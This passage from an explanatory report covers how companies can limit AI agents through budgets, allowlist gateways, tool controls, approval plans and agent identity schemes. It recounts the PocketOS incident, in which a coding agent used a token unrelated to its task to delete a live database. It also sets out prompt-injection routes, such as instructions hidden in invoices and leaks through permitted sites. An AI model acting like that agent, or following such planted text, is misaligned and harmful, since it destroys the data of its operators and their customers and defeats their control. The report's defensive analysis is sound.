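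Shared limits also need reliable identities. Malhotra points out that if an agent can choose its own name, it can use up the allowance for "Sachin" and continue as "Sachin two". His team therefore has a separate program attach the identity to each request, and any jobs the agent starts inherit it. Likewise, a limit for each responsible party would achieve little if invoice-agent-07 could register fifty new agents under fifty new owners.

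### Counting money, records and recipients

A limit on the number of calls counts a €90 payment the same as a €9,000 one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends restricting the details of each request as well as the number of calls, including the recipient, the amount and how much data comes back. The company can also limit totals over time, as in the following illustrative budgets for all copies of the invoice agent.

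| What the system counts | Budget for a day | What a limit on calls would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid | €100,000 | A few payments can be very large |
| Supplier records read | 200 | One search can return the whole supplier list |
| Supplier records changed | 5 | One bulk update can change every record |
| Outside recipients | 80 | One email can go to a thousand addresses |

The token-bucket formula also works for these quantities. If the agent has a budget of €10,000 that refills at €50 a minute, it can pay at most €10,500 in ten minutes, however it divides the payments. In one of Mohammadi's tests, attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass each agent's limit. The individual limits let all of it through, but a shared budget stopped it at $459,000.

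Malhotra suggests setting an agent's budget by asking how much it can do, how quickly, what it can undo and who will notice. After the deletion incident, a neighbouring team capped deletions per hour, with separate limits for each kind of resource and each namespace (a section of the system that belongs to a particular team or purpose). An agent might reasonably get a larger allowance for deleting its own jobs than for changing a namespace that many people share.

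Mohammadi goes further and charges each action for the loss likely to remain after any refund or recovery. The charge is small for a cancelled draft order and large for a signed long-term contract. In a simulation with both refundable and final purchases, this allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a simple cap on face value, without exceeding the tolerated loss. But the charges have to be estimated, and when they were half what they should have been, the agents exceeded the tolerated loss in 32% of runs without the system detecting it. Charges that are too high block work, which is easier to notice, so an uncertain company should err on the high side.

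A budget limits the total damage but doesn't prevent harmful actions that stay within it. A single €1,840 payment to a thief falls well within all the budgets in the table, and an agent can disclose a confidential file in seconds. Irreversible actions therefore need further protection, such as a person's approval.

### When limits are too tight

Limits can get in the way of useful work, as Muruaga's system did in tests where the agents also had ordinary tasks to complete. When the system refused every action that needed approval, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points. When the test simulated a person approving those actions, the rate still fell by 8.6 points. In an office simulation, the stricter version reduced completed tasks from 96.2% to 81.5%. Few managers would accept that reduction for routine invoices, though they might for payments to new suppliers.

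If the official agent keeps failing, Alice may simply give it her password, and the company's limits on the agent's own identity would no longer apply. Malhotra describes a milder version of the same problem. If a team removes an agent's permission to delete, a person has to press Enter for it whenever a deletion is legitimate. Asking people to approve each request may not help much either, because of approval fatigue. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, though many of those requests may have been sensible.

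A refilling budget is a better compromise for routine actions. The agent needs no approval within its allowance, and nobody has to file a request for it to continue after a busy period. The company can record a few weeks of normal work and set the allowance somewhat above the busiest day. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget half the size of the tolerated loss still let through 93% of routine purchases made before the price rise. The main drawback came after the rise, when agents that had spent the budget had to wait for it to refill. An attacker could cause the same delay by making an agent waste its budget.

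When the agent needs more permissions, it can group several requests to its owner into one. In an attack simulated by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent that was supposed to be summarising a list of reported problems asked its owner for access to 22 private code repositories in one request. This is much easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate prompts. The researchers also propose that owners should consider making an extra permission permanent if the agent repeatedly needs it, and should remove permissions it no longer uses.

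Malhotra's neighbouring team lets people bypass the deletion cap in exceptional cases, but the bypass does not work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command. This gives people a legitimate way to finish urgent work without handing over their credentials.

The company can also limit how fast Alice's own account can make payments. If she processes sixty invoices a day, a cap of thirty payments an hour will almost never affect her. An agent using her login could reach the cap within seconds, and the alert would give the company a reason to ask her what the official agent couldn't do.

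## How should destinations and destructive actions be limited?

Invoice-agent-07 can send the company's negotiated prices to a supplier's rival in a single email without exceeding any of its budgets. To prevent this, the company has to restrict where the agent can send information. It also has to limit what the agent may do inside the systems it can reach, because a single payment or deletion may be impossible to undo.

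### Refusing by default

A destination limit restricts which outside systems or recipients an agent may contact. If the limit is a list of forbidden sites, an attacker can get around it by registering a new web address for a few euros. An allowlist, which permits only the destinations on it, is safer because it also blocks sites that nobody at the company has considered.

As with limits on pace, software outside the model has to enforce the list. The company can run the agent on a network with one way out, through a program called a gateway. Whenever the agent tries to contact another system, the gateway works through these steps:

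1. It checks the agent's credential to establish which agent is calling.
2. It looks for the destination on that agent's list.
3. It checks the requested operation and, for an email, every recipient.
4. It forwards or refuses the request, and records it either way.

The list for the invoice agent might look like this:

```text
default: refuse

finance-system    read invoices and orders, create drafts, request payments
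mail-server       send only to addresses on the supplier list
exchange-rates    read only
```

All the company's email leaves through one server, so an entry that permitted that server without restricting recipients would let the agent email anyone. The supplier list has to come from the company's own records, since a fraudster can put any address in an email. The agent must not be able to edit that list, or it could approve its own destinations.

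Because web traffic is normally encrypted, a gateway that only forwards it can see which site the agent contacts, but not which page it requests or what it uploads. To check those details, the company has to let the gateway decrypt the traffic, and an attacker who takes over the gateway can then read the decrypted traffic too.

Allowlists also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly says that sandboxes, the isolated environments in which coding agents can run, are safe but need someone to configure each new capability. Maintaining an allowlist is little work for an invoice agent whose destinations change a few times a year. An agent that researches new suppliers on the open web would be nearly useless with a short list, so the company would do better to keep private data away from it.

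### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A supplier can steal its rivals' prices by hiding instructions to an AI agent in an invoice, but only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data to outsiders. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

| What the company removes | Why the theft fails | What the invoice agent can no longer do |
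|---|---|---|
| Access to quotations | The agent has no prices to send | Compare invoices with agreed prices |
| Text from outside | The supplier cannot plant an instruction | Read invoices |
| Outside email | The prices stay in the company | Ask suppliers about missing order numbers |

The agent has to read invoices, so the company can only restrict its access to the quotations and what it can send by email. An ordinary program could compare the prices and report only whether they match, so the agent would never see the quotations. The company could also replace free-form emails with a template in which the agent fills in an order number. The agent could still leak a price in an eight-digit number, so the gateway should check that the order exists and belongs to that supplier.

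Some tools that seem only to read can also send data out. An agent that can open any web page can send data out this way, even if the company has given it no way to send email. If the agent requests a page whose address ends in "?price=1840", whoever runs the site can find the price in the site's logs.

These limits protect against leaks, but not against every kind of harm. The fraud involving the email about the paper supplier's bank details required no private data and no outgoing message. The agent only had to change a record in a system it was supposed to use.

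### Leaks through permitted sites

Data can still leak through a permitted site if the site accepts public posts. Suppose the company lets the agent look up paper prices on an online marketplace where anyone with an account can post public questions to sellers. An attacker hides text in an invoice instructing the agent to post the quotations as a question. The gateway allows the request because the site is permitted, and the attacker reads the quotations on the marketplace.

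Parkinson and colleagues cite a similar attack on a coding agent. The agent published the contents of private repositories on a public page of the same code-hosting site, so blocking every other site would not have helped.

An attacker can also use a permitted site that has no public pages. If the company allows a file-storage service, the hidden text might include a key to the attacker's account there. The agent then uses that key to upload the quotations to the attacker's account. The upload goes to the same address as the company's own files, so the gateway can't distinguish the two by destination.

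Each entry on the list should therefore specify the operation and the account as well as the site. The company could let the agent read the marketplace's price pages but not post. For the storage service, the gateway could attach the company's credential itself and reject requests that contain a different one. Before letting an agent write anywhere, the company should find out who can read what the agent writes.

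### The October 2026 practices

US government agencies recommend similar limits, though mainly for organisations quite unlike Alice's. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST published on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists ten voluntary practices. The agencies advise operators to limit agents' network access, with a strict allowlist where possible, and to route any necessary access through a monitored gateway. They also recommend restricting communication between agents to intended channels and building a way to stop agents quickly.

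The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Operators should test a gateway before relying on it, because it is of little use if the agent can find another way out that they forgot about. After an incident, operators should confirm that the allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

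NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices primarily for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but add that they "may also apply to deployers". Alice's company could not follow some of them. For example, a lawyer's summary in the National Law Review lists preserving the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as evidence after an incident, but a company that rents a model does not have the weights.

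The agencies' definition of an "SI control incident" also excludes actions caused by prompt injection. If hidden text in an invoice causes the agent to leak prices, the leak counts as an instructed action under this definition, even though the company never wanted it. An allowlist can help because the gateway blocks forbidden destinations regardless of why the agent tries to reach them.

An executive at the security vendor Mitiga criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He also objects that the layers the agencies want operators to monitor do not include identity, meaning the tokens and access grants a deployed agent uses to act. Mitiga sells security services, but his point about identity is a good one for companies like Alice's, which often can't inspect a vendor's model or servers but can monitor what each token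 does in their own systems.

Such companies may get more guidance from NIST, which plans to update its main incident-response guide and cover incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For now, the May guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including CISA and the NSA, fits their needs better. TinyFish quotes it as advising organisations to put reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency.

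### Sorting the invoice agent's tools

To apply that advice, the company can sort the agent's tools by how hard a mistake would be to undo. Reading doesn't change the company's records. Staff can easily correct a reversible change. An outside communication puts information beyond the company's control, and a destructive action is difficult or impossible to undo. The company might assign controls as follows.

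| Tool | Type | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or its order | Reading | Automatic permission |
| Create or edit a draft entry | Reversible change | Automatic permission |
| Delete a duplicate draft | Destructive unless the system keeps a copy | Recoverable deletion |
| Ask a supplier on file for an order number | Outside communication | Automatic permission, using the template |
| Email any other address | Outside communication | No access |
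| Pay a matched invoice to the account on file | Destructive action | Delayed execution |
| Pay a new supplier for the first time | Destructive action | Second approver |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Destructive in its consequences | No access |
| Delete a supplier or a ledger | Destructive action | No access |

A change to a supplier's bank details can't always be fully reversed. If a payment goes out before Alice restores the old number, correcting the record will not return the money. The agent can pass the request to Alice, who phones the supplier to confirm the change. If the finance system has a single "update supplier" tool that changes both bank details and phone numbers, the company should split the tool in two or have the gateway check which field the agent is changing.

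*Recoverable deletion* hides an item and erases it only after a waiting period. This complicates software, because other parts of the system have to ignore the hidden items. In *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, Willison summarises the programmer Brandur Leach's proposal to move deleted records to a separate table instead. Staff can recover them from there, and the system can easily erase them when the retention period ends, which also helps companies with a legal duty to erase personal data.

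The agent must not have permission to empty this table, or it could delete everything in two steps instead of one. It could also destroy a record without deleting it, by overwriting every field, so the company needs earlier versions and backups that the agent's credentials give no access to. The waiting period has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice a problem. In the AISI exercise, three days passed before the alert, so a 48-hour period would already have ended.

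*Delayed execution* gives people a chance to cancel an action before it takes effect. The finance system could send Alice a list of the agent's payments at 3 p.m. and hold them until 4 p.m. She might notice that the paper supplier appears twice. She is less likely to spot a convincing fake invoice, and the delay doesn't help if she is on holiday and nobody else checks the list.

A *second approver* should be someone other than the person who gave the agent the task. The approver needs to see the payee, account and amount that the finance system will use, because the agent's summary may be wrong. The approval should cover only those details, so that it does not apply if the agent then tries to pay a different account. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) describes how two existing standards can do this. Rich Authorization Requests puts the details of an action in the request for permission,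 and Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication lets the user approve the action outside the agent's session.

The best way to control some tools is not to provide them. The developers of Prisma, a database tool, removed its reset command in version 8 because coding agents keep wiping live databases (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). This prevents one easy mistake, but an agent with a password that gives it broad access to the database could still delete the data in other ways.

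### The "destructive" label in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol has a label that might seem to do this sorting for the company. The maker of a tool can attach hints about what it does:

```json
{
  "name": "update_supplier",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true
  }
}
```

The first hint indicates that the tool can change something. The second indicates that it may delete or overwrite existing data, and a value of "false" means that it only adds data. If the maker leaves out the second hint, a tool that makes changes is treated by default as potentially destructive. The program that runs the agent can use these hints to decide when to show a warning or ask for approval.

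However, the protocol does not enforce these labels. A tool's maker may mislabel it by accident, or maliciously label a deletion tool as read-only. The protocol's specification tells developers to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a server they trust. Even if a label is correct, the program that runs the agent may ignore it.

A label can also mislead when the tool's maker is honest. The maker of a payment tool could reasonably label it non-destructive because it only adds an entry to a ledger, but the company may never get the money back. The same goes for a tool that sends email. Alice's company can treat a "destructive" label as a reason for caution, but it should not relax its controls because a tool is labeled safe. It has to classify the tools itself and enforce those classifications in the gateway or the finance system.

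An agent may also bypass the labelled tools and contact the underlying system directly, as a coding agent did in April 2026 when it deleted a small software company's live database.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, published the primary account of the incident, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the day after it happened. He was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

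The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume, which held the live database, along with the volume's backups.

The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

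The loss was temporary. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and reports that the company recovered all the data. The deletion had made the ordinary backups appear unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Auth0 retold the story in June without mentioning the recovery, so a reader could easily conclude that the data was permanently lost.

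The agent used what this report calls a borrowed credential, although nobody at PocketOS had chosen to give it that access. Auth0, which sells identity software for agents, nonetheless blames the practice of giving an agent the same access as a human operator. A separate, narrow identity would not have helped if the agent could still read and use Crane's token. NIST also warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access.

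| Control | Likely effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| A token that could only manage domains | Railway would have refused the request |
| Keeping the token where the agent could not read it | The agent would have had no credential to use, unless it found another |
| Confirmation through a person's phone or email | The deletion would have waited for an answer |
| Recoverable deletion | The service would have gone down, but PocketOS could have restored the data |
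| An allowlist of sites | Probably none, because the agent's task involved Railway |
| A written rule against destructive actions | None, because the agent had such rules and broke them |

A narrower token is the clearest fix, but the two accounts disagree about whether Crane could have created one. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, down to the environment, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database. But Crane needed to manage domains, presumably including the live service's. A project token for the live environment might still have allowed the deletion, since Abdelwahab does not describe limiting such a token to particular operations.

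Recoverable deletion alone would have saved the data, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but requests sent directly by software took effect at once, even though software can make the same mistake much faster than a person. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week later that the 48-hour period now applied to software requests too.

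When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true. The deletion request and the written rules are better evidence, and together they show that the rules did not restrain the agent.

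### How well people review requests

Crane demands that destructive actions require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself. This would help only if the person receiving the request reads it properly. In its August post, NIST warns that relying too heavily on human approval leads to "consent fatigue". It compares the problem to an attack in which a criminal who has stolen a password sends login prompts to the owner's phone until the owner approves one. Users whose agent keeps asking for permission can similarly get used to clicking "allow" just to keep the work moving.

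NIST notes that an agent may also use approval prompts to request passwords or other sensitive information. A user in the habit of answering these prompts may hand over a password, which would let the agent act under the user's name. The company should therefore make sure that approval prompts never include requests for credentials.

The best figures on how often users approve an agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and the rate had risen to 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so neither figure shows that users were careless.

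A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the developer site Hyrax, which reports Anthropic's results, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline during the session.

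Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. People may also be less careful in a test than with their own files. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue, and even the early rate is too low for a company to rely on. The classifier is not enough to prevent destructive actions either, since it let through 116 of the dangerous commands. If people reviewed those and caught them at the testers' average rate, they would stop about 16 and miss about 100.

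If Alice had to approve four steps for each of her 60 daily invoices, she would see 240 prompts a day and pass the fiftieth during the thirteenth invoice. An afternoon request to change the paper supplier's bank details would look much like all the others.

### Approving a plan in advance

Model providers are developing "flight plans", which NIST presents as an alternative to constant prompts. The user approves a set of actions before the agent starts instead of approving each one separately. NIST expects these plans to reduce consent fatigue and keep sensitive information out of prompts, but it discusses them in only one sentence and cites no tests.

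For the invoice agent, a plan might look like this:

```text
Valid today until 18:00

For each invoice received before 09:00:
    read the invoice and its order
    create a draft entry
    if they match, the supplier has been paid before
    and the total is at most €2,000:
        schedule payment to the account on file

For anything else: stop and ask Alice
```

Alice can read this in a minute. If three invoices need her attention, she makes four decisions that day instead of 240. Changing bank details is not part of the plan, so the request in the fraudulent email would reach her as one of the few exceptions.

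A program outside the model has to enforce the plan, as with the allowlist. The agent should also write the plan before it reads the invoices. Otherwise, hidden text in an invoice could make the agent add a harmful step, which Alice could then approve along with the rest. For routine work, the head of accounts could write a standing plan without any input from the agent.

Some evidence suggests that people examine plans more carefully than individual prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with about 3% of prompts, and infers that they read the plans. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without having noticed any danger. The 39% also comes from ordinary use, not from a test with planted dangers, so it does not measure how often people would catch a harmful step.

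A plan also can't foresee every step. If the agent often needs a delivery note that the plan doesn't mention, the company should add that step, or Alice will soon be answering prompts all day again. Payments to new suppliers should stay outside the plan and go to a second approver, who might see two or three a week. The company can measure how well this works by occasionally sending the approver a request that ought to be refused, such as a payment to an invented supplier, with the transfer disabled.

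## Should a website treat a person's agent as that person?

Alice's company can recognise invoice-agent-07 because it issued the agent's identity. An online shop doesn't issue identities to its customers' agents, so it can't recognise them this way. Suppose Alice asks a personal agent to buy a kettle from a shop where she has an account. The agent works in her browser, where she is logged in. It compares a few kettles and orders one with her saved card, and the shop's log records Alice as the buyer.

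Alice may buy the kettle herself, but people disagree about whether she may have software buy it for her and whether the software must disclose that it is software. A shop could decide these two questions separately. It could allow agents only if they identify themselves, or it could refuse all agents, even those that identify themselves.

### The delegation gap

An account's terms usually cover what the holder may do, but not whether she has to do it by hand. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, call this missing rule the "delegation gap". Existing digital rights don't fill it. Data portability law, for example, may let Alice take her order history elsewhere, but a shop can comply and still ban agents from her account.

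Zhang and Xu propose a narrow "delegation right". Under it, Alice could authorise an agent to use her account, and she could withdraw that permission at any time. She would remain the customer, and the agent could do only what she is already allowed to do and has authorised it to do. The right would not cover an agent that gets around security systems, defeats the tests that websites use to screen out bots, or ignores limits on how fast it may act.

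An economic model of who should decide whether a website treats a person's agent as that person has three parties: the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform, such as a shop. Each spends money or effort before anyone knows how they will divide the benefits. The user sets up her preferences and learns to monitor the agent, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform pays for fraud prevention and reliable servers. Contracts can't settle everything in advance because websites and agents keep changing. If the platform can block the agent at will, it can wait until the others have invested and then demand a large share of the benefits, a problem economists call "hold-up".

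The model divides the benefits by the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds by joining the project, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that shopping agents create €60 million of value if all three parties cooperate. If the shop has a veto, there is no value until all three have joined, so whoever joins last adds the full €60 million. Each party is last in a third of the possible joining orders and therefore receives €20 million. If adapting the agent costs the provider €24 million, it won't do so, even though the project would create €60 million of value.

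Now suppose users have a right to delegate, and the user and provider can create €48 million without the shop's cooperation. The shop adds €12 million when it joins last and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is €4 million. The other two receive €28 million each, and the provider goes ahead.

The provider may still neglect safety. Suppose its agent will cause €12 million of harm, mostly to the shop and other customers, and a €3 million safeguard would prevent it. If only €2 million of the harm falls on the provider, it saves money by skipping the safeguard. Zhang and Xu prefer "certified delegation", under which the shop must admit agents that meet verifiable standards but may refuse the rest.

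| Who controls access | Provider's share | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | €20 million | Does not adapt the agent |
| The user | €28 million | Adapts the agent, skips the safeguard |
| The shop, except for certified agents | €28 million if certified | Adapts the agent, pays for the safeguard |

Zhang and Xu recommend different rules for different services. In a shop, an agent mostly saves its user time. In a messaging service, it also reads what other people wrote without their agreement, so the case for the platform's control is stronger.

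The model is a good explanation of why neither side should have an absolute right. But its simulations use assumed values, so they cannot measure how much useful investment has been prevented by platforms' bans. The proposal also depends on someone being able to certify agents reliably and cheaply. In the example above, if the certificate cost the provider €5 million instead of €3 million, the provider would make no profit and would not build the agent.

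### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*, Amazon first asked Perplexity in November 2024 to stop deploying such agents.

Amazon sued a year later, alleging that Perplexity had disguised its agent as an ordinary person using the Chrome browser. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports a further allegation that Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to evade it. If that is true, Comet would probably fall outside Zhang and Xu's delegation right, which excludes agents that bypass security systems.

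Perplexity first argued that users' login details stay on their own devices and that Amazon was more interested in showing users advertisements (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also said that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon said that Comet created security risks, but it also makes its own shopping agents, so it may have had a commercial motive as well as a genuine concern about security.

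Amazon's central claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against hacking. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, found that Amazon would probably succeed and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she considered the user's permission insufficient without Amazon's. The ban never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

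At the appeal hearing in June, Perplexity likened the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant does much more than a browser, and that Perplexity itself had compared it to an efficient human shopper. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

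The appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the injunction on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out how the judges understood Comet to work:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
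4. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser.

On this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges therefore attributed the access to the user and described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

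The ruling concerns only the word "access" in these laws and the version of Comet described to the court. It does not oblige Amazon to admit agents, and the judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users. If Alice is the one accessing the shop, the shop might have a claim against her instead of the company that makes her agent.

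The reasoning also depends on where the software runs. Alice could let an agent buy a kettle with the same permission whether it ran on her laptop or on its provider's servers, but in the second case the provider's servers would contact the shop directly. A court might well treat that as access by the provider. This possibility gives companies a legal reason to run agents on customers' devices, although the shop has much the same need to know what it is dealing with either way.

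### From hacking law to contract

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

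Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had cut some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon has not yet proved these claims. If the mobile version turns out to contact Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the August ruling may not protect it.

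In September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its shop. Customers who had sent the agent there saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's terms. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them.

An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which have the same obligations to restaurants. The comparison supports requiring agents to disclose themselves better than it supports giving businesses a veto over them. A delivery app offers a restaurant's food to the public, whereas Alice's agent acts for one existing customer, on her authority and in her own account.

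### Signing requests with Web Bot Auth

For disclosure to work, the shop needs a way to check it. A browser normally identifies itself with a short line of text, and any program can copy that line. Web Bot Auth, a proposal developed at the IETF, uses a digital signature instead. It works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard location on its own website.
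2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software attaches a signature made with the private key. It also attaches the name of the site it wants to visit, an expiry time and the location of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
4. The site checks that the signature matches the key, covers this site's name and has not expired.
5. The site decides whether to serve the page, slow the agent down or refuse.

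In simplified form, the agent might add these lines to its request:

```text
Signature-Agent: agents.example
Signature-Input: site=shop.example; created=10:42; expires=10:43; key=key-7
Signature: (the signature itself)
```

Because the signature covers the site's name, a dishonest shop that receives the request can't reuse the signature to pose as the agent at another shop. The expiry time limits how long the signature can be reused at the same shop. The operator can also include a single-use number so that a site can reject a repeated request.

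A successful check shows only that the signer controls the private key, as with a signed token. If a well-known company runs agents.example, the shop can be fairly confident which company operates the agent and whom to contact about a problem. If a stranger registered the website yesterday, the check only lets the shop recognise the same operator next time. Web Bot Auth does not establish that the operator is honest or competent, so the shop still has to decide which operators to trust.

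The signature also reveals nothing about the user, because the operator can sign requests for Alice and a million other customers with the same key. The shop knows the order is for Alice only because the agent is using her logged-in account. The signature doesn't show what she asked for either, or whether prompt injection has misled the agent. A delegation token like those used inside companies could include her spending limit, but the shop would have to trust whoever issued it.

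Signing requests is difficult for agents like Comet that run on users' computers. If every copy of the browser contained the operator's private key, someone would soon extract it and use it to sign requests from other software. The operator could instead keep the key on its servers and sign each request there. It could also give every copy a different key, but then sites could use the key to track one person's browser across the web.

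An unsigned request does not necessarily come from a person, because an agent posing as Alice can leave the signature out. A shop can use Web Bot Auth to recognise agents that sign their requests, but it needs other methods to detect the rest.

### A different number for every site

Solving some problems requires a link to the person or company behind the agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a proposal for such a link, developed at a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and other organisations. An agent would register with an independent registry, which would record who is responsible for it. The agent would then show websites a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", a number that does not reveal who the responsible party is.

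"Pairwise" means that there is a separate number for each pairing of an agent and a site. The registry could calculate it like this:

```text
number = H(secret, agent, site)
```

H hashes the three inputs, and only the registry knows the secret. If Alice's agent returns to the kettle shop, the inputs are the same, so the shop sees the same number and can recognise a repeat visitor. A bookshop sees an unrelated number. The two shops can't tell from the numbers alone that they dealt with the same agent, but the registry can trace either number back to Alice.

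Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the car's owner. The identifier is more private than a plate in one respect, because every camera records the same plate and anyone with enough cameras can follow a car.

A site could ignore the number, confirm only that the registry issued it, or ask for parts of a profile containing the agent's model, permissions and responsible party. The workshop's participants want stricter checks for riskier activities, much as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive records and disclose them through a legal process if the agent caused harm, though finding the owner would not by itself settle who is liable.

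The design also has to handle copies. If each agent gets its own number, a ticket tout could register a thousand agents and appear to a concert site as a thousand customers. The registry could instead base the number on the responsible party, so the site could apply one limit to all the tout's agents without learning the tout's name. Alice would lose some privacy, since a site could then tell that her shopping agent and her medical research agent belong to the same person.

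### The case against compulsory identifiers

Many people tell a personal agent things they would not tell a shop, such as an illness they are worried about or a job they hope to leave. If the law required every such agent to have an identifier, a registry of those identifiers would list the people behind the agents. If sites contacted the registry at each visit, it could also record which sites each agent visited.

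Better design can reduce the second risk. The registry could sign a short-lived statement for the agent to carry, and sites could check the signature without contacting the registry. But a cancelled registration would then appear valid until the statement expired. The first risk is harder to remove, because the registration is useful only if somebody keeps a record linking the agent to Alice. Legal limits on disclosure protect her only where courts are willing to refuse the government. In a country without independent courts, a compulsory registry could make surveillance easier.

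One response is to require identifiers only from agents that act for businesses and public bodies. This would protect most private users but would be easy to abuse. The ticket tout could claim that all thousand agents were personal, and a concert site would have trouble proving otherwise.

Pairwise numbers make it harder for websites to track people, but they help Alice least when she shops. The kettle shop and the bookshop both have her name, address and card details, so they can match their records without an agent number. The numbers protect her better when she has not logged in, for example when her agent reads about an illness on several medical sites. But a site that only serves public pages has little reason to know who is responsible for a visitor unless the visitor overloads it.

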